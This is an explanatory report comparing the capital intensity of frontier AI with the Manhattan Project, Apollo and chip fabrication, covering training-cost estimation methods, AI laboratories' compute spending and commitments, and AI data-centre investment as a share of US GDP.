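# How capital-intensive is frontier AI? A comparison with the Manhattan Project, Apollo and chip fabrication

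## What does it mean to call a technology capital-intensive?

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems available at a given time. Companies build and run them in data centres full of specialised chips, and they now spend sums once associated with national efforts such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States in the Second World War, or the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone spent more than $210 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally of their spending (Fitzgerald, 2026). Such spending is called capital expenditure, or capex.

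Frontier AI is expensive to build, like a nuclear programme, but cheap to copy, like software. A finished model is a computer file that anyone who holds it can duplicate for almost nothing, and later developers can often match its abilities for less than the first developers spent. Whether a few companies and governments keep control of the most capable systems, or those systems spread widely, depends partly on which resemblance matters more. A claim that AI is "capital-intensive" therefore needs to specify which cost it refers to, over what period, and compared with what.

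### Training, weights, inference and compute

A model learns during training, when developers feed it huge amounts of text, images or other data and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model whenever its output is wrong. The largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then refine the model in further rounds of training.

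The connection strengths are the model's weights, a long list of numbers that a developer can store as a file. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, calls a model open if the developer publishes its weights. A closed model stays on servers the developer controls, and users can only send it requests.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or do work. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular service produces billions of answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already accounted for most AI computation. The cost of a data centre is therefore a poor guide to the cost of training a model, since much of the equipment is used to serve customers.

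"Compute" can mean either a quantity of calculation, usually counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), or the hardware that does the calculating.

### Share of GDP and share of revenue

Textbooks usually measure capital intensity as the amount of equipment per worker. People who write about AI spending tend to use two other measures. One divides the spending by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The other divides a company's capital expenditure (capex) by its revenue.

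On the first yardstick, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Some of that equipment is unrelated to AI, so the rise of 1.2 percentage points is a better indicator of AI investment than the level.

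Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrates the second. It had revenue of $127.58 billion in the same quarter, and its capex exceeded the cash from its operations, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Fitzgerald gives Alphabet's full-year capex guidance as $195–205 billion. That averages about $50 billion a quarter, or roughly 39% of the third quarter's revenue.

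The ratios of capex to revenue and capex to GDP can move in opposite directions because revenue and GDP grow at different speeds. Suppose an industry spends $300 billion a year on capex and earns $500 billion in revenue in a $30 trillion economy. Its capex is 60% of revenue and 1% of GDP. A few years later, it spends $600 billion and earns $1.5 trillion, while the economy has barely grown. Capex has fallen to 40% of revenue but doubled to 2% of GDP, so the industry has become less capital-intensive from an investor's point of view and more so from a finance minister's.

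The ratio of capital spending to revenue helps show whether a company can keep spending. When capital spending exceeds operating cash flow, the company must borrow, sell shares or draw down savings. The ratio of spending to GDP measures how much of a country's output the effort absorbs, so it is more useful for judging how many countries could attempt it. Only the GDP ratio works for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which were government programmes with no significant sales. Both ratios apply to chip manufacturers, which have revenue.

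### Four distinctions in measuring cost

Suppose a project spends $1 billion in its first year, then $2 billion, $4 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion. Its cumulative cost is $10 billion and its peak yearly cost is $4 billion. Comparing the peak year of one such project with the lifetime total of another would make identical projects appear to differ by a factor of 2.5. This mistake is easy to make with AI spending because the published figures cover different periods. For the same four companies, Fitzgerald reports $210 billion for a quarter, guidance of $720–740 billion for 2026, and more than $2 trillion over their lifetimes. The lifetime figure includes everything the companies built before the AI boom, yet about a quarter of it dates from the first nine months of 2026. A finished government programme has a final cost, but for an industry that is still growing, someone has to choose which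 years to add up, and that choice can determine the result of the comparison.

Buying equipment also differs from using it up. A company that buys a $10 billion cluster of chips with a useful life of four years, and trains a model on it for three months, still owns most of the cluster's value afterwards. The amortised cost of the training run is the part of the purchase price that the run consumed:

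$10 billion × (0.25 years ÷ 4 years) ≈ $0.6 billion

Energy comes on top. The answer depends somewhat on how one assumes that hardware loses value. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assumed that chips lose value as better ones appear, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with about 72% of its price after one year. Their formula comes to roughly this:

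amortised cost ≈ value at the start × years of use × 0.32

For the imaginary cluster, that gives $0.8 billion. The choice of method changes the result far less than the choice between acquisition cost and amortised cost. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated about $800 million to acquire the hardware and $40 million in amortised hardware and energy.

Cottier and colleagues point out that acquisition cost indicates the barrier to entry and the financial risk, while amortised cost is the better guide to the economics of making and selling models over time. A developer can also rent. Cottier and colleagues' estimates from cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice their amortised estimates. At that ratio, three months on the imaginary cluster would cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. A renter can therefore enter the field for a fraction of the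 $10 billion, but only if someone else has already bought the machines and is willing to rent them out.

Comparisons across decades raise a different problem, because adjusting for inflation and comparing shares of GDP can give very different results. Suppose a government spent $2 billion on a project when GDP was $400 billion, and prices have since risen tenfold and real output eightfold. Adjusted for inflation, the project cost $20 billion in today's money. But it took 0.5% of GDP, which is $160 billion in today's $32 trillion economy. The inflation-adjusted figure measures what the money could buy, so it suits the question of whether a company today could pay for the project. The GDP share measures the burden on the society that paid for it. The gap between the two figures widens as the economy grows, so a modern project can easily exceed an old one on the first measure while falling short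 on the second.

All of these are ways of counting what it costs to do something once. For a product made of information, the second time can be a different matter. Such goods are "costly to produce but cheap to reproduce", in the words of Shapiro and Varian (1999), in *Information Rules*, a book on the economics of information. Most of the expense goes into the first copy. Three costs need separate names:

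| Cost | What it pays for | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|---|
| First-copy cost | The first developer to reach a capability trains a model that has it | $1 billion |
| Copying cost | Someone who already has the weights duplicates the file | A few dollars |
| Replication cost | A second developer reaches the same capability independently, two years later | $100 million |

Replicating a model gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve, because a given level of performance then requires less investment in compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect. Copying a model is cheap from the first day, but only for someone with access to the file, whether the developer published it, shared it or had it stolen. Unlike a pirated film, which plays on any laptop, a stolen frontier model is of limited use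 without the servers to run it, and serving millions of people takes a great many.

Distillation, a common technique in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", falls between copying and replication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a cheap way to gain capabilities that works only if a teacher already exists. The cost of a distilled model therefore understates the cost of independent replication.

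### Why forecasters code technologies by cost

One way to forecast how widely a new technology will spread is to look at what happened in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Choosing the cases by feel is risky, since nuclear weapons and the Internet both come easily to mind and point to opposite conclusions. Forecasters can choose more systematically by coding the technologies, which means scoring the new one and each past one on the same defined attributes. They then give the most weight to the closest matches.

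Some evidence suggests that structure of this kind helps. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions that parties would make in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Accuracy rose to 46% when experts listed analogies and rated how similar each was to the conflict, and an administrator derived the forecast from the ratings. It reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. The study did not test forecasts about technologies, and the method is only a modest aid, since its forecasts were still wrong more than half the time overall.

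*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared the unit cost of energy technologies with the time each took to grow from 1% to 50% of its market. Technologies with cheaper units tended to spread faster, but unit cost explained only about 22% of the variation. Cars were the striking exception. A car costs little compared with a power station, but cars spread slowly because roads and much of social life had to change around them.

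That scale is hard to apply to AI because it is unclear what counts as one unit. The unit could be a data centre, a training run, a chip, a copy of the weights or a single chatbot answer, and their costs range from billions of dollars to a fraction of a cent. The same problem arises in adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz developed to explain how military innovations spread. The theory relies partly on "financial intensity", which lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare define as cost per unit of technology. That cost is easy to identify for an aircraft carrier. But Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI to "enabling" technologies such as electricity or the combustion engine, and the cost of a power station is a poor guide to who can use electricity.

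A technology's cost is also distinct from its controllability, although people often conflate the two. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, coded four technologies on several attributes, including whether developers faced high barriers to entry and whether there were physical assets that a government could control. Nuclear technology had both, and encryption (software that scrambles messages) had neither. Genetic engineering had low barriers but controllable assets, such as cell cultures. The Internet also had controllable assets, and its barriers fell over time. Vermeer chose these cases because influential people had already proposed them as models for AI. They illustrate which combinations are possible, but four hand-picked cases can't establish how likely each combination is.

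### The concentration hypothesis and its rival

The case for classing AI with concentrated technologies starts with cost. If a frontier model needs billions of dollars of equipment, few actors can afford to build one. Those few need large sites, which a government can find more easily than a program on a laptop. Once it knows who the actors are and where they work, it can inspect them, license them or cut off their supplies. Sastry and colleagues rest much of this argument on four properties of the hardware. Large clusters are detectable because they house thousands of chips and draw a great deal of power. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer. Officials can count computing power and verify the count. Finally, a few firms dominate key stages of chip production, which makes those stages choke points. The most extreme case is the Dutch company ASML, which the USCC notes is the only maker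 of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

This is a hypothesis, and each step could fail. Organisations can rent clusters, so they can train on them without owning them. Concentration also does not mean monopoly. Vermeer recalls that the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, although some American policymakers had expected the United States to remain the only country with such weapons indefinitely. Still, only ten countries have built or acquired them, out of dozens that could have.

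The rival hypothesis is that a model that is very expensive to make once but almost free to copy may spread as software does, whatever the first developer paid. Sastry and colleagues themselves describe data, algorithms and trained models as easy to share and "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Encryption offers a historical parallel, since United States export controls failed to stop the spread of either the algorithms or the software. Vermeer concluded that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of model weights. However, the parallel is imperfect because encryption was also cheap to develop. AI is hard to classify because none of Vermeer's four cases clearly combines a very expensive first copy with nearly free duplicates.

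Both hypotheses could hold at once, for different generations of model. Alongside the access effect, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe a performance effect, in which the same investment buys a more capable model as efficiency improves. In their illustration, the largest investor reaches a given capability first, and is well beyond it by the time an actor with a moderate budget gets there. A government might then be able to oversee the newest systems while older ones circulate freely. How reassuring that is depends on how long the lag lasts and what the older systems can do.

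## How much does it cost to train a frontier model and run a frontier laboratory?

Most published estimates of a frontier model's cost cover only the final and largest training run. A company that wants to stay at the frontier also pays for experiments, failed attempts, later rounds of training, staff and the servers that run its models for customers. Outsiders long had to guess at those costs. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus for a public share sale, and its accounts now allow a direct comparison.

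### Pricing a training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so researchers estimate it from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive of its time. Their basic unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour.

The estimate starts with the price of a chip installed in a working cluster. The chip sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory and links to neighbouring chips. Judging by the prices of three generations of Nvidia hardware, the server raises the cost to about 1.64 times the price of the bare chip. The network between servers accounts for roughly 19% of a cluster's price, which multiplies the cost again by 1.23. A $10,000 chip therefore costs about $20,000 installed.

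The amortised cost follows as before, except that chip-hours, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, take the place of years of use:

amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 0.32 is the yearly rate of depreciation. Suppose a developer trains on 25,000 of these chips for 100 days, starting a year after buying them. By then, each chip is worth about $14,600. The run uses 60 million chip-hours at 54 cents each, so it costs $32 million on a cluster bought for $500 million.

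Energy is a separate calculation:

energy cost = chip-hours × rated power × average share of rated power drawn × overhead for cooling and power distribution × price of electricity

The imaginary run uses about $3 million of electricity, assuming that each chip and its share of the server are rated at 0.8 kilowatts and draw 75% of that on average, that overhead adds 10%, and that electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Energy is usually a small part of the total cost. Across the real models, it averaged 9%, compared with 44% for AI chips, 29% for the rest of the server and 17% for the network.

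Cottier and colleagues preferred this method but also tried two others. One multiplies chip-hours by the cloud rental price of the same chips. It is simpler but tends to overstate costs, because large developers own their hardware or negotiate private rates. The other covers a model's whole development, including experiments and research staff, but requires so much detail that they applied it to only four models. None of the three includes the cost of the data-centre building or of acquiring training data.

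### GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and the trend

The final training run of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, cost $30 million by the hardware-and-energy method, compared with $40 million for GPT-4, even though Gemini used more than twice as much computation. Part of the reason is that Google trained Gemini on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips it designs itself and does not sell. Cottier and colleagues priced TPUs between a low estimate based on manufacturing cost and a high one based on comparable Nvidia chips, whose prices include Nvidia's markup. A company with its own chips can probably train for less, but estimates of its costs are less certain.

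The whole-development method gives much larger totals. It puts GPT-4's hardware cost at $90 million, including experiments and other preparatory work. Across the four models, hardware made up 47–64% of the full cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Those hardware shares would put GPT-4's total at roughly $140–190 million.

Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, at 49%, partly because its chips were cheap and partly because Google listed 941 contributors, while OpenAI listed 284 for GPT-4. Staff costs are the least reliable part of the cost estimate. Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much time each contributor gave, and for most models they assumed a range of 5% to 80% of a full-time job. Much of the pay is also in equity, and without it staff costs fall to a third of the total or less.

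The trend is better established than the cost of any one model. Amortised training cost grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, doubling about every nine months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Because growth compounds, costs would rise 32-fold over five years at the low end of that interval and about 200-fold at the high end. The estimate was 2.5 times a year using cloud prices, and about 3 when models trained on TPUs were excluded. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027.

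Their data end in 2023. Epoch AI, the research group where most of them worked, publishes a list of later estimates by the same general approach:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (operations) | Amortised cost (2023 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million |
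| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost ten times as much to train as the next most expensive model on the list. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year since GPT-4, the most expensive training run in July 2025 would have cost about $300 million, so Grok 4 was above the trend. Training it took about 24 times as much computation as GPT-4 and cost about 12 times as much, so each operation cost about half as much.

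Epoch AI's list has no entry after Grok 4. If the trend continued from that model, the most expensive training run to date would cost around $1.8 billion at the end of 2026. This estimate starts from one unusually large run and could be badly wrong in either direction.

### What the final run leaves out

Before the final training run, developers test ideas on smaller models, and some of their attempts fail. Afterwards they refine and evaluate the model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that, with this work included, a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computation as the final run alone. They based the range mainly on GPT-3 and two models of similar size from 2022, so it may not describe current practice.

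One later stage, reinforcement learning, is expensive for a reason that a count of operations conceals. In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI converts computation into money as follows:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the work achieves. Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pre-training but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate its attempts as text, which uses chips less efficiently. Running 10²⁶ operations on chips with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, each rented at $2 an hour, would cost roughly $225 million at 25% utilisation and more than $550 million at 10%.

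Company-wide figures suggest that experiments are a very large expense. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI analysis. Most of the research compute probably went to experiments and unreleased models rather than to the final training runs of released models. Published costs for a single run, such as the low figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, exclude this spending.

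It is debatable how much of this spending to charge to any one model. An experiment in 2024 may inform several later models, and a company may learn from a failed run what to avoid for years. The cost of the final run is a reasonable guide to the cost of repeating a known recipe, but a company's total research budget is a better guide to the cost of discovering one.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

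Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to prospectus figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November, which Sacra's investor-research profile *Anthropic* summarises. The interim statements in that amendment are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

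| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion | 201% |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $16.3 billion | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | 58% |

Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but fell from twice its revenue to little more than half. An investor could reasonably conclude that the business had become less compute-intensive, even though a would-be competitor would have to match a budget almost four times as large.

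Anthropic spent more in the third quarter than in the previous six months combined, but its computing capacity did not grow as much as its spending. About $5.0 billion went on capacity rented under short-term commitments. Anthropic told investors that this capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, so a laboratory that underestimates its needs pays more to catch up.

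Anthropic's compute bill for that quarter was about 20 times the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run. The comparison is rough because the Grok 4 figure is an amortised cost in 2023 dollars, while Anthropic's bill includes its suppliers' profit margins and the cost of serving customers.

Serving customers took the smaller part. In the first half of 2026, most of Anthropic's compute expense went to research and development and less than a third to customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, up 135% from a year earlier. That is 27% of the half-year compute expense, which agrees with Downing. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives about 44%, so research took a growing share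 even as sales soared. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing in the half-year, but this exceeds Anthropic's entire compute expense and presumably includes other research costs.)

The split is consistent with the view of Sastry and colleagues that inference accounts for most AI computation, because they were describing the whole industry, which includes many companies that run models but never train a large one. Accounting categories also differ from technical ones. When a model generates attempts during reinforcement learning, or helps Anthropic's own researchers, the chips are performing inference for research.

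OpenAI's spending is larger but less well documented. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. That implies about $17 billion for 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's accounts for that year, made public through the journalist Ed Zitron, show total costs of $34 billion. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. This is roughly consistent with the $17 billion estimate, although some of the payments to Microsoft may not have been for compute, and OpenAI had other suppliers.

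Compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Both companies' spending is growing faster than the cost of single training runs, which Cottier and colleagues found grew 2.4-fold annually. Projections of a laboratory's spending based on the historical cost of training runs will therefore probably be too low. The periods and methods differ, however, so the gap doesn't prove that final training runs are shrinking as a share of budgets.

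### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Press coverage of the prospectus gave far larger numbers. Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease computing capacity for many years ahead, and within days of the filing, reporters' totals for these agreements ranged from $475 billion to about $800 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) give different totals. Anthropic then published its own totals in amendments on 2 and 10 November, as reported in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

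| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Future purchases from cloud companies |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026–27, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–31 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All compute commitments, without a breakdown |
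| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchases and leases, including contracts signed after 30 September and leases that have not started |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | Purchases and leases, updated |

The totals differ mostly because only some include leases, and partly because of new contracts. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the amendment, according to Rijo. Even the highest total excludes a further $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that do not fix a dollar amount.

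The agreements also differ in how firmly they bind the company. Some are "take-or-pay" contracts, under which Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the machines. But about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, nearly a quarter, is under agreements that include termination rights or depend on conditions not yet met. For example, according to SpaceX's May prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. The payments would total about $45 billion over the full term, but the notice period commits Anthropic to less than $4 billion.

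These totals cover future capacity that Anthropic will later divide between training, experiments and customers, so none of them is a cost of training. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion before the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, at about $30 billion a year. The $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 is the part most comparable with current expense. It is about 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized expense, but less than a tenth of the $900.9 billion.

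The commitments are a better measure of the financial risk of staying at the frontier. Customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September, according to Sacra, and many can reduce their usage with little or no notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. If it orders too little, it may lose customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast of demand, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still meet its obligations if growth falls short.

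A laboratory does not need to have all this money in advance. According to Forlini, Anthropic's suppliers are helping to finance its expansion, with up to $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) took Anthropic as a test case and concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. This suggests that an organisation could reach the frontier without enormous funds of its own. Entry would still be difficult, because a newcomer would have to persuade the same few suppliers to offer it similar terms.

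Renting also moves the capital spending onto other companies' books. When Amazon builds a data centre for Anthropic, the construction cost appears in Amazon's capex and the rent in Anthropic's expenses or commitments. Adding Anthropic's $900.9 billion to the capex of the hyperscalers, the large data-centre companies that supply it, would therefore count many of the same machines twice.

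## What share of the economy goes into AI data centres?

Published estimates of capital spending on AI data centres range from under 1% to about 3% of US GDP in 2026. They differ mostly because of whose spending they count, where it took place and in which months.

### Capital spending in 2026 and 2027

Capital spending by six listed companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX) was at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Klein. Their quarterly capital spending has tripled since the start of 2025 and grown sevenfold since the end of 2022. An annual rate is one quarter's spending multiplied by four, so in a fast-growing industry it exceeds the calendar-year total.

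The market-research firm TrendForce forecasts calendar-year totals for nine companies: the same group without SpaceX, plus China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October it forecast $957 billion for 2026, up 106% from 2025, and over $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The five American companies account for nearly 90% of the 2026 total, judging by an earlier version of the forecast in Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

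These forecasts go out of date quickly. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the 2026 figure at $830 billion in May, and it had reached $887 billion by early August. The 2027 figure is much less certain. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) found in June that none of the five American companies had issued formal guidance for 2027, and used contracts, leases and revenue targets to estimate a total of $1.09 trillion. If the American share stays near 90%, TrendForce's forecast implies about $1.35 trillion for the same companies, roughly a quarter more.

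### How the published shares differ

The lowest estimate comes from Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, an analysis for Epoch AI. It puts AI-related investment in data centres at about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, and adds up three components:

- **Computers.** The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes business investment in computers and related equipment, but does not separate AI servers from office laptops. Epoch AI extends the category's 2015–2022 trend, as a share of GDP, to the present and attributes everything above the line to AI.
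- **Construction.** The Census Bureau publishes spending on data-centre buildings.
- **Networking.** The official series on communications equipment also covers telecoms and ordinary office networks, so Epoch AI starts instead from the sales of Arista, which makes network switches. Dividing Arista's data-centre revenue by its market share gives a world market of about $36 billion a year in late 2025. Epoch AI assigns 70% of that to the United States and adds an estimate for Nvidia's switches.

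The American part of that switch market is about $25 billion, less than 0.1% of GDP, so an error there would matter far less than an error in the trend line for computers. The method understates AI investment if businesses are buying fewer ordinary computers to pay for AI servers, and overstates it if ordinary purchases are also above trend. Epoch AI reports that growth in the category since mid-2023 closely follows both American imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers, which suggests the trend line is roughly right.

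Klein's 2.5% for the third quarter is three times as high, but it includes telecoms equipment and computers unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's equivalent total for computing infrastructure of every kind was 1.5%. Subtracting each series' normal level brings the two much closer:

Epoch AI, first quarter: 1.5% − 0.7% (2015–2022 average) = 0.8%

Klein, third quarter: 2.5% − 1.3% (2009–2024 average) = 1.2%

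Klein's wider category raises both the normal level and the current one, so much of the difference cancels out. Two more quarters of rapid growth probably explain much of the remaining 0.4 percentage points.

A third approach divides the companies' worldwide capex by US GDP. Wachter and Wachter took $755 billion for five companies in 2026 and a GDP of $31.5 trillion, which gives 2.4%, and they estimated 3.4% for 2027. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, reports a consensus forecast of roughly 3% a year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4% in 2025. On the latest quarterly numbers, spending has already reached that level. The six companies' $1 trillion is 3.1% of a GDP of $32 trillion. (Wachter and Wachter assumed that GDP would grow 3% a year in dollar terms, but it grew 6% over the year to the first quarter, so $32 trillion is probably closer for 2026.)

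Estimates that include software are even higher. Apricitas (2026) reached 3.5% of GDP, using data to late 2025, by combining data centres, computers and more than $750 billion a year of software investment. But most of that software is hard to attribute to AI, since Klein found that software investment has kept growing at its pre-ChatGPT pace.

| Measure | Period | Share of US GDP | What it counts |
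|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | AI-related computers, buildings and networking in the United States |
| Klein, above average | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.2% | Rise in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells since 2009–2024 |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2026 forecast | 2.4% | Five companies' capex worldwide |
| Klein, total | Third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% | All computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells |
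| Six listed companies | Third quarter of 2026 | 3.1% | Six companies' capex worldwide, at an annual rate |

### Spending abroad, other capex and leases

Company accounts include spending worldwide, so a data centre that Microsoft builds in Ireland adds to its capex but not to the investment counted in US GDP. Epoch AI estimates that about 70% of hyperscaler capex is spent in the United States, the same share it gives for the switch market.

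Some of the capex has nothing to do with AI. Amazon, the biggest spender, also builds warehouses. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve economists, reports that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. A much larger share of its new spending goes to computing. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, though part of that serves ordinary cloud customers. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimated that AI made up about 75% of the five largest companies' combined planned capex for 2026. The proportion is probably higher now, because AI has driven most of the increase in capex since that estimate was made in December 2025.

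But Soto and colleagues warn that headline capex could increasingly understate AI investment as hyperscalers rent more of their data centres from other companies. Wachter and Wachter estimated that the five hyperscalers' totals leave out $38 billion spent by xAI and four smaller cloud companies in 2025.

### Imports and prices

Imported chips count as investment but add nothing directly to GDP. Suppose an American company imports $10 billion of servers from Taiwan and pays American builders $3 billion for a data centre to house them. Investment rises by $13 billion, but statisticians subtract the $10 billion of imports because they were made abroad, so GDP rises by $3 billion.

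Imports greatly reduce the contribution of AI investment to economic growth. Apricitas calculated that AI investment, net of imports, contributed only 0.3 percentage points to the economy's 4.4% annual growth rate in the third quarter of 2025. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that a year later, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, but surging imports of chips and other AI equipment again held back GDP.

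The subtraction is correct for measuring AI's contribution to growth, but not for measuring the size of the effort. The company in the example still spent $13 billion that it could have used for something else.

A share of GDP compares two sums in current dollars, so it is also a poor guide to how much computing power the money buys. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that memory chips will absorb 47% of major cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, partly because their prices have soared. Capex can also rise without adding chips to data centres. TrendForce raised its forecast of capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60% mainly because servers cost more, shortages have pushed up the price of parts, and some suppliers now demand payment in advance, according to *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial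 site 金融界.

Official statisticians count a faster chip as more equipment. Epoch AI notes that, by this measure, investment in computers has grown even faster than dollar spending on them.

### From 3.1% to 0.8%

Rough corrections explain most of the gap between the table's highest and lowest figures. The corrections start from the six companies' $1 trillion, and all shares use a denominator of $32 trillion.

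| Step | Annual rate | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Six companies worldwide, third quarter of 2026 | $1,000 billion | 3.1% |
| Go back to the first quarter, and leave out SpaceX | $600 billion | 1.9% |
| Keep the 70% spent in the United States | $420 billion | 1.3% |
| Keep the 75% tied to AI | $315 billion | 1.0% |
| Epoch AI's estimate for the first quarter | About $255 billion | 0.8% |

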